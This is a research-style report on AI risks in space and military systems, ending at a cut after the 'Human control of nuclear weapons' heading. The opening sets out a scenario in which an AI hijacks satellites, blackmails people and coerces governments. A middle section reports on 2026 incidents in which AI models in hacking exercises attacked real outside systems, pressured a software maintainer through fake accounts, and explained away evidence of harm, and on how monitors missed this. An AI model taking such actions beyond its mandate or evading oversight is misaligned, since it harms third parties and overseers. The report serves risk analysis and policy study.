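At first the AI stays hidden while it collects pictures and radio signals, trades on what it learns about ports and harvests, and gathers material for blackmail. It then leaks selected pictures to influence elections or wars, and gives one side in a conflict better information than the other has. Finally it interferes openly with navigation, markets and broadcasts, and offers to stop for governments that comply with its demands.

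On these assumptions, the AI can easily cause disruption and can coerce people to a limited extent, but it can gain control only briefly, and only in places that depend heavily on satellites. It cannot keep power because operators can disconnect the ground stations it uses, and the United States, Russia, China and India have all shown that they can shoot satellites down. The AI cannot replace what it loses, while people on the ground can repair networks and switch to cables. In this scenario, satellites mainly add to other sources of power, such as armies or cyberattacks on the ground.

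That conclusion holds up well, partly because some of the assumptions favour the AI. The open phase relies heavily on false navigation signals, which most commercial satellites cannot send. Today's false signals come mainly from transmitters on the ground, which this AI does not have. The AI's leverage is also limited, because a threat is worth roughly the daily cost multiplied by the days needed to recover. Even a full 30-day GPS outage would cost the United States between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent of a year's output, depending on which study is right. A government might pay a ransom on that scale, but it would not hand over power.

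Excluding military satellites is harder to justify. They are better protected, but the flaws that Pentagon testers have found in new weapon systems suggest that such an AI might still break in. Including them would raise the possible damage more than the chance of lasting control. An intruder who corrupted missile warnings might provoke a nuclear war without being able to govern anything afterwards. The ladder measures power gained, so it doesn't account for an attacker who only wants destruction. The limit on what the AI can do on Earth is also artificial, because an AI able to break into a dozen satellite companies could presumably break into banks and power companies too, and would then have less need of satellites.

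### If interceptors were in orbit

Orbital interceptors could remove the main reason a hijacker's power fades. Space Force leaders already discuss using them for combat in space as well as missile defence, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The interceptor in the American Physical Society's study can change its speed by 4 km per second, at least 40 times as much as a shoebox-sized satellite can. In ten minutes it could reach a satellite roughly 2,300 km away. In theory it could also climb to the height of GPS satellites in about three hours, although a sensor built to find a hot missile plume might not find a cold satellite.

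Someone who controlled the 7,800 interceptors in the Congressional Budget Office's design could destroy a large share of the satellites in low orbit and create far more debris than any hijacked commercial fleet could. They could also shoot down rockets on their way up. The world launches a few hundred rockets a year, usually one at a time, and the system is designed to engage ten missiles at once. They could block replacement satellites and some of the missiles sent to destroy the interceptors, so other countries could no longer simply replace the satellites they lost.

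Even this control would have limits. Each interceptor works only once, so a large enough salvo of missiles would get through, and the fleet would need constant replacement as orbits decay. Most designs also need warning satellites and ground links to find their targets, and the owner could cut those off or retake the control centre. The interceptors could not bombard cities, because they carry no explosive warhead and have no heat shield to survive re-entry. They also could not stop aircraft, ships, artillery or low-flying cruise missiles, so they would not let anyone rule territory.

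A hijacker might do the most harm with very few satellites. An intruder who kept interceptors from firing could leave a country exposed just when its leaders were relying on them. An intruder who fired one at a Russian or Chinese rocket could make Moscow or Beijing believe that Washington had attacked, and neither would have a quick way to find out who had given the order.

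## Could automation let a small group or an AI system act alone?

Unlike a hijacker, a president, a general or a company's owner already has access. The main safeguard against such people misusing strategic weapons is that they can't use them alone. Officers have to pass the order on, crews have to carry it out, and any of them could refuse. Automation reduces the number of people who can refuse. It has already done so for large satellite fleets and could do so for interceptors in orbit, but it has hardly done so for nuclear missiles. An AI system acting against its operators would not need even the few people who remain. In 2026 several AI models went well beyond what their testers intended, though none of these cases involved a satellite or a weapon.

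### When people refused

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to an officer on board, the captain thought war had begun and told the crew to get the nuclear torpedo ready. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer also on board, talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

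An officer's refusal to carry out an order often fails to stop the operation. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. A court sent him to prison for five years, and his soldiers went in under another officer.

Armed forces also discourage refusal. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. A launch crew can check that a code is valid but can't see why the order was given, so the refusals that matter most come from people senior enough to understand the situation, like the Soviet commanders who agreed to ignore the coup plotters in 1991.

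The arithmetic still favours large numbers. If an order needs *n* people to act, and each would refuse with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

chance that the order goes through = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, an order that needs 40 people goes through 13 per cent of the time, and one that needs four goes through 81 per cent of the time. In practice, people watch each other, so one refusal can set off more. A leader can also replace those who refuse, as happened in Beijing, but this takes time and attracts attention.

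### The argument about AI-enabled coups

The fullest version of the worry is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and loses power if enough of them stop cooperating.
2. AI systems may become able to do most of those people's jobs.
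3. Governments will adopt such systems, perhaps hastily, because they are cheaper or faster and because rivals are doing the same.
4. Whoever controls the systems' instructions can then use force without asking anyone else to take part.

A head of state could seize control openly by having the armed forces buy systems that put the leader's orders above the law. A company's boss or a few engineers could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on when helping to build later models. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, hacking and weapons research that would otherwise take thousands of specialists.

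Plotters would not need an AI with aims of its own, and a perfectly obedient one would serve them best. But if they relied on AI, they would have few people left to watch it, so they would have trouble stopping it if it turned out to be less obedient than they thought.

The third step is the easiest to doubt, because armed forces adopt new weapons slowly and machines need people to fuel, repair and supply them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that a plotter would not need a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out. This is a fair reply for a coup in a capital city, where a few thousand loyal machines could seize the ministries and broadcasters. It applies less well to satellites and interceptors, which can't occupy buildings.

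### How many people stand in the way

The coup argument concerns mainly soldiers, officials and researchers, so applying it to satellite and missile crews takes some inference.

The worry that automation could let a small group or an AI system act alone applies more to satellites than to missiles. Starlink's satellites already avoid collisions without human approval, so control lies with the people who set the thresholds, write the software and send out the updates. In July 2025, a single fault in SpaceX's software caused a worldwide Starlink outage. Someone who wanted to misuse the fleet would need the people who write, check and release that software to cooperate or fail to notice, and outsiders don't know how many people that is.

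If orbital interceptors have to fire within seconds of a warning, nobody will have time to refuse a particular shot. People would have to refuse earlier. An officer could refuse to switch the system to automatic, and engineers could refuse to write rules that let it fire at, say, another country's satellite launches. Both groups would probably be small. An engineer who adjusts a threshold also may not know how somebody else intends to use it, whereas officers in a missile battery know when they are firing.

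The argument that automation could let a small group or an AI system act alone is hardest to make for nuclear missiles. An American launch still takes several officers, but the president alone decides whether to launch, and crews train to act within minutes. Automating the launch centres would therefore remove less independent judgement than one might expect from the number of officers. Automating the work of the senior advisers and commanders who might question an order would remove more.

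### One owner's decision

Companies already run some systems that armies depend on, and their owners answer to fewer people than generals do. Elon Musk ordered staff to switch off Starlink over part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025). Surveillance drones went dark, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). The loss of communications also disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav.

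Brovko, a journalist at the Ukrainian news site Babel, relays Reuters' finding that engineers in California carried out the order and deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Employees may see little reason to refuse an owner's order about the company's own satellites. The Asian Age (2025), which reprinted the investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations. People familiar with the incident talked to reporters nearly three years later.

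Musk has repeatedly denied giving such an order, and a SpaceX spokesperson told Reuters that its reporting was inaccurate. The episode is separate from a better-known one in Crimea that same September. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there during a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage had never been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to enable it. If the Kherson report is accurate, it is the more serious of the two, because cutting off troops during an attack is harder to defend than refusing to extend service for one.

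### How much depends on SpaceX

SpaceX does a large share of American military space work, though no single figure covers all of it. In April 2025 the Space Force planned 54 of its most demanding launches over five years and assigned 28 to SpaceX, worth about $5.9 billion of the $13.7 billion total. Reuters reported in 2024 that the company was building hundreds of spy satellites under a $1.8 billion contract. The contract for aircraft-tracking satellites is separate.

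Other companies make Golden Dome's ground-based interceptors and are competing to build its orbital ones, and SpaceX has lost its place in the group writing control software for armed satellites. An analyst in Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) therefore overstated SpaceX's role in July by writing that it "is now building nearly every layer of the shield".

A supplier has influence over customers who depend on it, even if it never uses that influence. In June 2025 President Trump suggested cancelling government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Carrying it out would have hurt SpaceX as well as NASA, so each had leverage over the other.

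Gopalaswamy and Dant expect the same problem with more sensitive software, the program that would choose which Golden Dome interceptor to fire at each missile. It needs data from every contractor's sensors and on what every weapon can do. If one company owned it, they write, it would become "a single point of failure and a source of leverage over the government".

Most of that leverage would come from the supplier's ability to delay updates, raise its price or forbid certain uses, because a government would have no quick replacement during a crisis. These actions can leave a country undefended, but they wouldn't let the company fire weapons. To make the system act for the company, someone would have to change its rules without the government noticing, which is the hidden loyalty in the coup argument. Buyers who can read and test the code have some protection against this, but a flaw or hidden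 loyalty is much harder to find in a large neural network than in written rules.

A supplier can also restrain the government by refusing its demands. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A government can replace a language model more easily than satellites already in orbit, so it would have a much harder time working around a satellite company that refused. That would be a safeguard only if the company was right to refuse.

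### AI models that broke into real systems

An AI system could also act without anyone ordering it to. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity tests in which AI models attacked uninvolved outsiders. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four such incidents involving its Claude models. A fifth came to light in July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The table describes all five.

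| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it treated the target |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's tests | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Concluded that it was inside a copy of the whole internet, then noticed its mistake and stopped |
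| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a company's user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI's tests | Submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it | Called the maintainer a simulated persona |

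All five began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack. UK AISI had connected its models to the internet on purpose. It also switched off some safety filters because it wanted to see the most that the models could do, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

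Such behaviour was rare in Anthropic's records. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as its four. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in the British tests, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have all disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

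### What the investigators concluded about motive

In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, but by September it no longer accepted that explanation. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer responses one at a time, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during its attack. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, cooperation between agents or attempts to evade oversight.

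Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, came to a similar view of the British incident, which they call "motivated reasoning". They took the model's running summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulator with no internet connection, and separately asked it whether going ahead would do harm.

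After about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. The explicit ban had far more effect than the evidence of harm, but a weapon that attacked in about one of every eight cases where it was told not to would be unusable.

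Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays of the British test, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models between 0 and 13 per cent. Some newer models attack less, though Järviniemi and colleagues think that Opus 5.5 may have held back partly because it suspected its conduct was being tested.

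The finding that the models had no goals beyond the task fits the evidence from both investigations, but it rests largely on what the models wrote while they worked, and models don't write down everything that shapes their choices. Anthropic was also judging its own product, so it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records. The finding doesn't excuse the British case, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real person.

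### Why no satellites, and what could carry over

None of the incidents involved space or weapons because the exercises didn't direct the models toward either. The models were looking for a hidden file and went after whatever looked like a way to reach it, such as a software library, an online account or a company that shared a name with the fictional target. They had a computer and an ordinary internet connection. A launch crew's equipment isn't on the public internet, and the command link of a modern military satellite requires keys that these models had no reason to look for. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could take over a satellite if it tried.

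But the confusion between exercise and reality could carry over to military systems. Armed forces rehearse constantly, often on the equipment they would use in war. On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live computers at NORAD, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, taking reality for an exercise, and explained away the evidence against it. An agent that did this in a missile defence system could fire at a real rocket while recording a drill in its log.

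### Which replies hold for which software

Skeptics often argue that control software has no goals beyond its task, which is true of written rules and small learned controllers. The network that turned InnoCube, for example, only converted readings into wheel torques and had no means of representing an operator. Such software can fail badly, as DART did, but it can't plot against its operators. It also can't refuse orders, so it would serve a usurper as well as a lawful commander. Its narrowness therefore removes the worry about a rogue AI but not the worry about a small group.

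The same reply doesn't work for language-model agents, because the models in the 2026 incidents did damage while pursuing their tasks and, as far as anyone can tell, had no other goals. In principle an agent could also object to an unlawful order, as a person might. Some of the models did try to stop, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But a model that calls an attack harmful when asked, and then carries it out, cannot be relied on to refuse.

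Another common answer is that armed forces keep people in charge of the use of force. Where this is true, it is a good defence against an AI system acting alone, whatever the kind of software, provided those people see evidence the software hasn't filtered. It is a weak defence against a small group, because one person is enough to satisfy the rule, and that person may belong to the group.

Supporters of automation also point out that crews make mistakes, as the Patriot and Vincennes shootings show. Software may well do better than tired people at a narrow job that engineers can test thousands of times, such as dodging debris. But accuracy tests can't measure the value of having people who can refuse a wrong order. People can also be wrong to refuse, and many could die if a crew held back during a real attack.

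Nobody has comparable test results for a language-model agent in charge of a weapon, and a second program that checks the first doesn't necessarily replace a second officer. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block a model while it works, reliably caught the same behaviour.

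## Which laws and policies already apply?

The main space treaties date from the 1960s and 1970s, and they bind governments, not companies or hackers. None mentions AI or limits how autonomously a satellite may operate. If someone took over a satellite or a weapon in orbit, lawyers would have to rely on older, more general rules about weapons, responsibility and damage.

### Weapons in orbit

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty binds more than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In Article IV they promise not to put in orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, people commonly take "weapons of mass destruction" to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though the treaty does not define the term. An interceptor that destroys a missile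 by hitting it is none of these, so the article does not ban it. The article also does not ban ballistic missiles, which cross space without going into orbit.

The treaty appears to allow conventional weapons in orbit, although some analysts read its repeated references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space. Article IV bars states from testing "any type of weapons" on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the negotiators did not use those words for orbit. Governments have also behaved as if conventional weapons were allowed. In January 1975, for example, the Soviet Union fired an automatic cannon mounted on a space station, according to the Polish magazine CHIP.

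Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty restricts weapons by type, regardless of who or what controls them. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit even under the strictest human control, and its rules are the same for a fully automatic interceptor as for one that an officer fires. Any party can leave the treaty by giving a year's notice.

### Governments answer for companies

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a government is internationally responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own, and must provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of the companies' activities. If SpaceX broke the treaty, other countries would complain to the US government.

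The United States licenses launches, remote sensing and communications satellites, but it has no clear system for newer work such as servicing satellites or removing debris, according to *Regulating Space Debris* in Issues in Science and Technology. Both jobs require a craft that can approach and grip another object, which makes them the commercial activities closest to an attack. In 2017 the lawyer Laura Montgomery told a House subcommittee that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty did not by itself oblige private operators to seek permission. John Goehring replied in a law journal that the obligation to authorise and supervise was real.

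Supervision requirements also barely cover hacking. A 2020 presidential directive on space cybersecurity recommends, but does not require, that American operators protect their command links with authentication or encryption. The same year, the FCC considered requiring encrypted commands for satellites with engines and decided against it.

### Warning the neighbours

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests. A government must consult before going ahead if it has reason to think its plans, or its companies' plans, could harmfully interfere with another country's peaceful activities. A country that fears such interference may ask for consultation, but the article sets no deadline and no penalty for refusing.

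These duties barely restrict satellites that shadow others. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter of the SIPRI arms control yearbook, finds no explicit duty to give notice of a close approach or to keep a distance. Russia could argue that Kosmos-2612 flew near X36 without interfering, and that supplying pictures for military strikes is not a peaceful activity anyway.

In *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, Ormsbee (2025), who directs space law at the US Air Force Academy, argues that automation has made Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obsolete. He starts from the 2021 Starlink–OneWeb encounter. He reasons that consultation assumes people have time to talk, while software moves satellites in a split second. He wants the law to accept instant consultation between machines, and regulators to make operators disclose how much they rely on autonomy. He would also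 widen the definition of "harmful interference" to cover the combined effects of many automated systems, and make a state whose software causes a collision pay for later damage from the debris.

The argument about time is weaker than it looks. Starlink's software usually has hours to act, because it works from predictions that the US military updates every eight hours. Governments can also consult once, before a fleet flies, about how it will behave, much as SpaceX and other operators agree in advance whose satellite will move. The text of Article IX places the duty on governments, although Ormsbee writes that it binds non-state actors.

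He is more convincing when he says that nobody knows what counts as harmful interference. In 2021 China's space station moved twice to avoid Starlink satellites, and China reported both encounters to the United Nations. The United States replied that the chance of a collision had been too low for an emergency warning. The Outer Space Treaty sets no threshold for deciding which of them was right.

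### Russia stops reporting its military satellites

The *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, in force since 1976, also requires governments to tell the United Nations the date and place of each launch, the satellite's basic orbit and its "general function". It has no exemption for military satellites. But governments need not report later manoeuvres, and they can describe the "general function" very vaguely. In 2018 Russia complained that the United States described its military satellites with a stock phrase about uses such as weather and communications.

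Russia's own entries were no better. The United Nations' *Registration data on space objects launched by the Russian Federation* (2025) lists Cosmos-2589, launched that June, as carrying out assignments for the Ministry of Defence. It gives the lowest point of the satellite's orbit as 426 km below the Earth's surface, so the figures cannot describe the orbit it eventually reached.

On 1 December 2026 Jonathan McDowell reported that Russia had told the United Nations it would no longer provide information on its military satellites. The first satellite missing from its filings was Kosmos-2600, launched on 5 February. News reports rely largely on his reading of the filings, but the details are consistent with it. UA.News' *For the first time in 60 years, Russia has stopped reporting* notes that Russia's list for February contains only a weather satellite.

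McDowell told Gohd (2026), in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, that Moscow relies on a Russian law and does not acknowledge that it conflicts with the convention. According to TASS's *Private space operators obliged to report launches to Roscosmos* (2025), that law requires private operators to report launches to Russia's space agency and exempts the Defence Ministry's satellites. It is an odd basis for the decision because it concerns reporting inside Russia, and under general treaty law a state cannot use domestic law to excuse a breach.

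Russia could have lawfully left the Registration Convention with a year's notice. *Notifications from States & Organizations*, a list kept by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), shows that it ratified the convention in 1978 and is still a party. Radars will still track Russia's satellites, but analysts will no longer have their official names and stated purposes. That matters most if Russia puts a nuclear weapon in orbit, because the ban in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty depends on other countries knowing what a satellite carries.

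### A collision that no person chose

Suppose a Finnish company pays to have a satellite launched from Florida on an American rocket. Months later, without any person's approval, the satellite's software steers it around some debris and into a Japanese satellite, which is destroyed.

Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), known as the Liability Convention, governments make claims against other governments. Japan would claim against a "launching State", which is a state that launched the satellite, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. The United States clearly qualifies. Finland's status is less certain because lawyers disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch that a private company buys, but Finland is still the country that has to supervise the company.

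Under the Liability Convention, a launching state is liable for damage in orbit only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The convention sets no standard of care for judging fault. Alex Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, fears that a state could escape liability by arguing that the machine acted on its own, so no person breached any standard.

That defence should usually fail, since people decided to fly the software, tested it and set its limits. If the company had told its software to ignore any collision risk below 1 in 100, far above the industry's usual threshold, Japan could point to that choice. The case would be harder if a learned controller passed every reasonable test and then did something nobody foresaw. Japan would then probably have to bear its own loss, as it would if a well-built satellite had an ordinary breakdown.

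Li proposes stricter standards of care for systems with more autonomy, and Ormsbee suggests asking what a reasonable person would have done. Either approach would make fault easier to define but not to prove, because the company holds the software and its records, and the convention does not oblige it to hand them over.

Debris from a collision can lead to further claims. If a fragment destroys an Indian satellite worth $100 million and both operators in that collision were partly at fault, India can demand the full amount from either operator's launching state. The two states then split the cost according to fault, say $70 million and $30 million, or equally if nobody can establish the shares. India would first have to show which collision the fragment came from.

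The rule is much stricter for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, where the launching state is absolutely liable and the victim need not prove fault. Li would relax this rule for AI systems that regulators had properly certified, but only once accepted standards exist. This would shift some of the cost to people under the satellite's path, who had no say in the risk. Other scholars whom Li cites see no difficulty in keeping absolute liability.

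Compensation can be hard to collect. If talks fail for a year, either side can call for a three-member commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound by it. After Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in a negotiated settlement. Neither the US nor the Russian government is known to have filed a claim after Iridium 33 and Kosmos-2251 collided in 2009.

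### If someone had hijacked the satellite

A launching state is absolutely liable for damage a satellite causes on the ground, even if someone hijacked the satellite. It escapes that liability only to the extent that the claimant country, or people it represents, caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. If a criminal gang from outside Japan brought the Finnish company's satellite down on a house in Japan, the United States, as a launching state, would still owe compensation even though it had done nothing wrong.

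If the damage happens in orbit, the launching state is not liable for the hijacker's fault, because it is not responsible for the hijacker. Japan would have to argue that the company was careless, for example because its satellite accepted unencrypted commands. No tribunal has decided whether weak security counts as fault. If the hijackers worked for another government, Japan could hold that government responsible under general international law, but it would need evidence linking them to that government, which nobody could produce for the interference with Landsat 7 and Terra.

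| Event | Who owes compensation under the convention |
| :--- | :--- |
| Software steers a satellite into another country's satellite | Launching states, if someone was at fault |
| A hijacker does the same | Launching states, if poor security counts as fault |
| A hijacked satellite injures someone abroad on the ground | Launching states, with no need to prove fault |
| A satellite injures a citizen of its own launching state | Nobody |
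| A hijacker switches off a service without damaging anything | Probably nobody, because "damage" means injury or harm to property |

An AI system that turned against its operators would fit the first row better than the second. The system is the company's own equipment, so the company could not blame an outsider, and the dispute would be about how carefully the company had chosen and supervised it.

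The hijackers themselves can be prosecuted if the police can find them. In 1986, the year John MacDougall overpowered HBO's signal, Congress made malicious interference with a communications or weather satellite a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

### Attacks on satellites that civilians use

Article III of the Outer Space Treaty extends the UN Charter to space. The Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Destroying another country's satellite would very likely count as force and jamming it for an hour probably would not, but states have not agreed where the line is.

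During a war, the law of armed conflict governs what each side may attack. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a satellite is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts these principles.

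A commercial satellite can therefore lose its protection. Russia has a serious argument that X36 is a military target in its war with Ukraine, since ICEYE's pictures help direct strikes. But potential harm to civilians still limits how Russia may attack it. Jamming X36 while it passes over Ukraine would affect few civilians, whereas destroying it could create debris that endangers other satellites. Attacking X36 might also be a use of force against Finland or the United States, neither of which is fighting Russia.

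In July 2025 Russia gave formal notice that it would treat European satellites that help Ukraine's armed forces as legitimate targets for jamming. It told the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, that it would avoid disrupting non-military services, according to The Moscow Times' *European Satellites Are Fair Game for Jamming Over Ukraine War* (2025). Russia's record gives little reason to rely on that assurance, since in 2024 France, Sweden and other countries complained of Russian interference that had reportedly replaced children's television with war propaganda.

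The protocol's drafters meant it to cover weapons that did not yet exist. Massingham and Stephens note that it regulates by principle instead of naming technologies, though they doubt its drafters foresaw everything AI-based autonomy might do. Its duties fall on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". If software picks which satellite to attack, the people who set the software's conditions have to weigh the harm to civilians beforehand. They can hardly do that unless they know who uses each satellite.

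### Keeping missiles from armed groups

The main global rule against non-state actors is Security Council resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. The Council adopted it in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. Governments may not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must also pass laws to stop non-state actors from obtaining them, guard the materials and control exports.

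UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under any state's lawful authority, which would include hackers and probably a mutinous general. But the only missiles and other unmanned systems it covers are those "specially designed" to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it excludes conventional missiles and satellites. When the Houthis were seizing Yemen's missiles, the Security Council needed a separate resolution in 2015 to forbid supplying them with arms.

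The G7 countries began the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles by limiting exports. Its 35 members agree to refuse nearly all sales of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and to examine sales of lesser systems and parts case by case. Suppliers can design missiles that fall just below these limits. For example, India and Russia originally gave their BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 km.

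The regime is a political understanding with no penalties, and China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan are not members. It does not limit what a country builds for itself. Its lists include software specially designed for missile guidance, but not general-purpose AI models. Most importantly, both measures are meant to stop people acquiring missiles, so they hardly apply to someone who takes command of a missile that a government already owns.

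### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people think it does. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

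The directive has no general exemption for space, so how far it reaches depends on what each system does.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Must senior officials review it? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Orbital interceptor that selects and engages missiles itself | Yes | Yes, unless they waive it for urgent military need |
| Supervised battery that defends a staffed base against missiles | Yes | No |
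| Jammer in orbit that selects its own targets | Yes | No, if it only disrupts equipment |
| Software that avoids collisions or analyses missile warnings | No, because it is not a weapon | No |
| Tool for attacking computers | No | No |

Two of these exemptions matter for a takeover because a program that analyses warnings and an AI agent that breaks into computers could each shape a decision to fire without coming under the directive. Supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles are also exempt from senior review. A lawyer could argue that a satellite is an unmanned vehicle, in which case a weapon guarding one in orbit might escape that review.

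The policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

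Critics want different things from the update. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls only for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS, a Washington think tank, would go further and treat the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system in its own right. For Golden Dome, the directive would then cover the software linking the satellites to the interceptors, as well as the interceptors themselves.

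The directive binds only the Pentagon, whose leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the rules to specific weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone has reviewed the planned orbital interceptors under the directive.

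## What are governments negotiating?

Governments are discussing new rules in four sets of talks, on AI in nuclear command, autonomous weapons, military AI in general, and weapons in space. Only the talks on autonomous weapons have a mandate to write rules, and governments have not decided whether those rules will be binding. None of the talks directly addresses the risk of an intruder, an insider faction or an AI system taking over a satellite or a weapon.

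All four subjects come up each autumn in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. The full Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, usually adopts the committee's drafts in December. Its resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which governments would resist a treaty. The table gives the results of the votes on 1 December 2025, from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

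| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Main opponents |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | :--- |
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Preventing an arms race in space | 177 | 2 | 1 | United States, Israel |
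| No first placement of weapons in space | 123 | 52 | 5 | Mostly Western states |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

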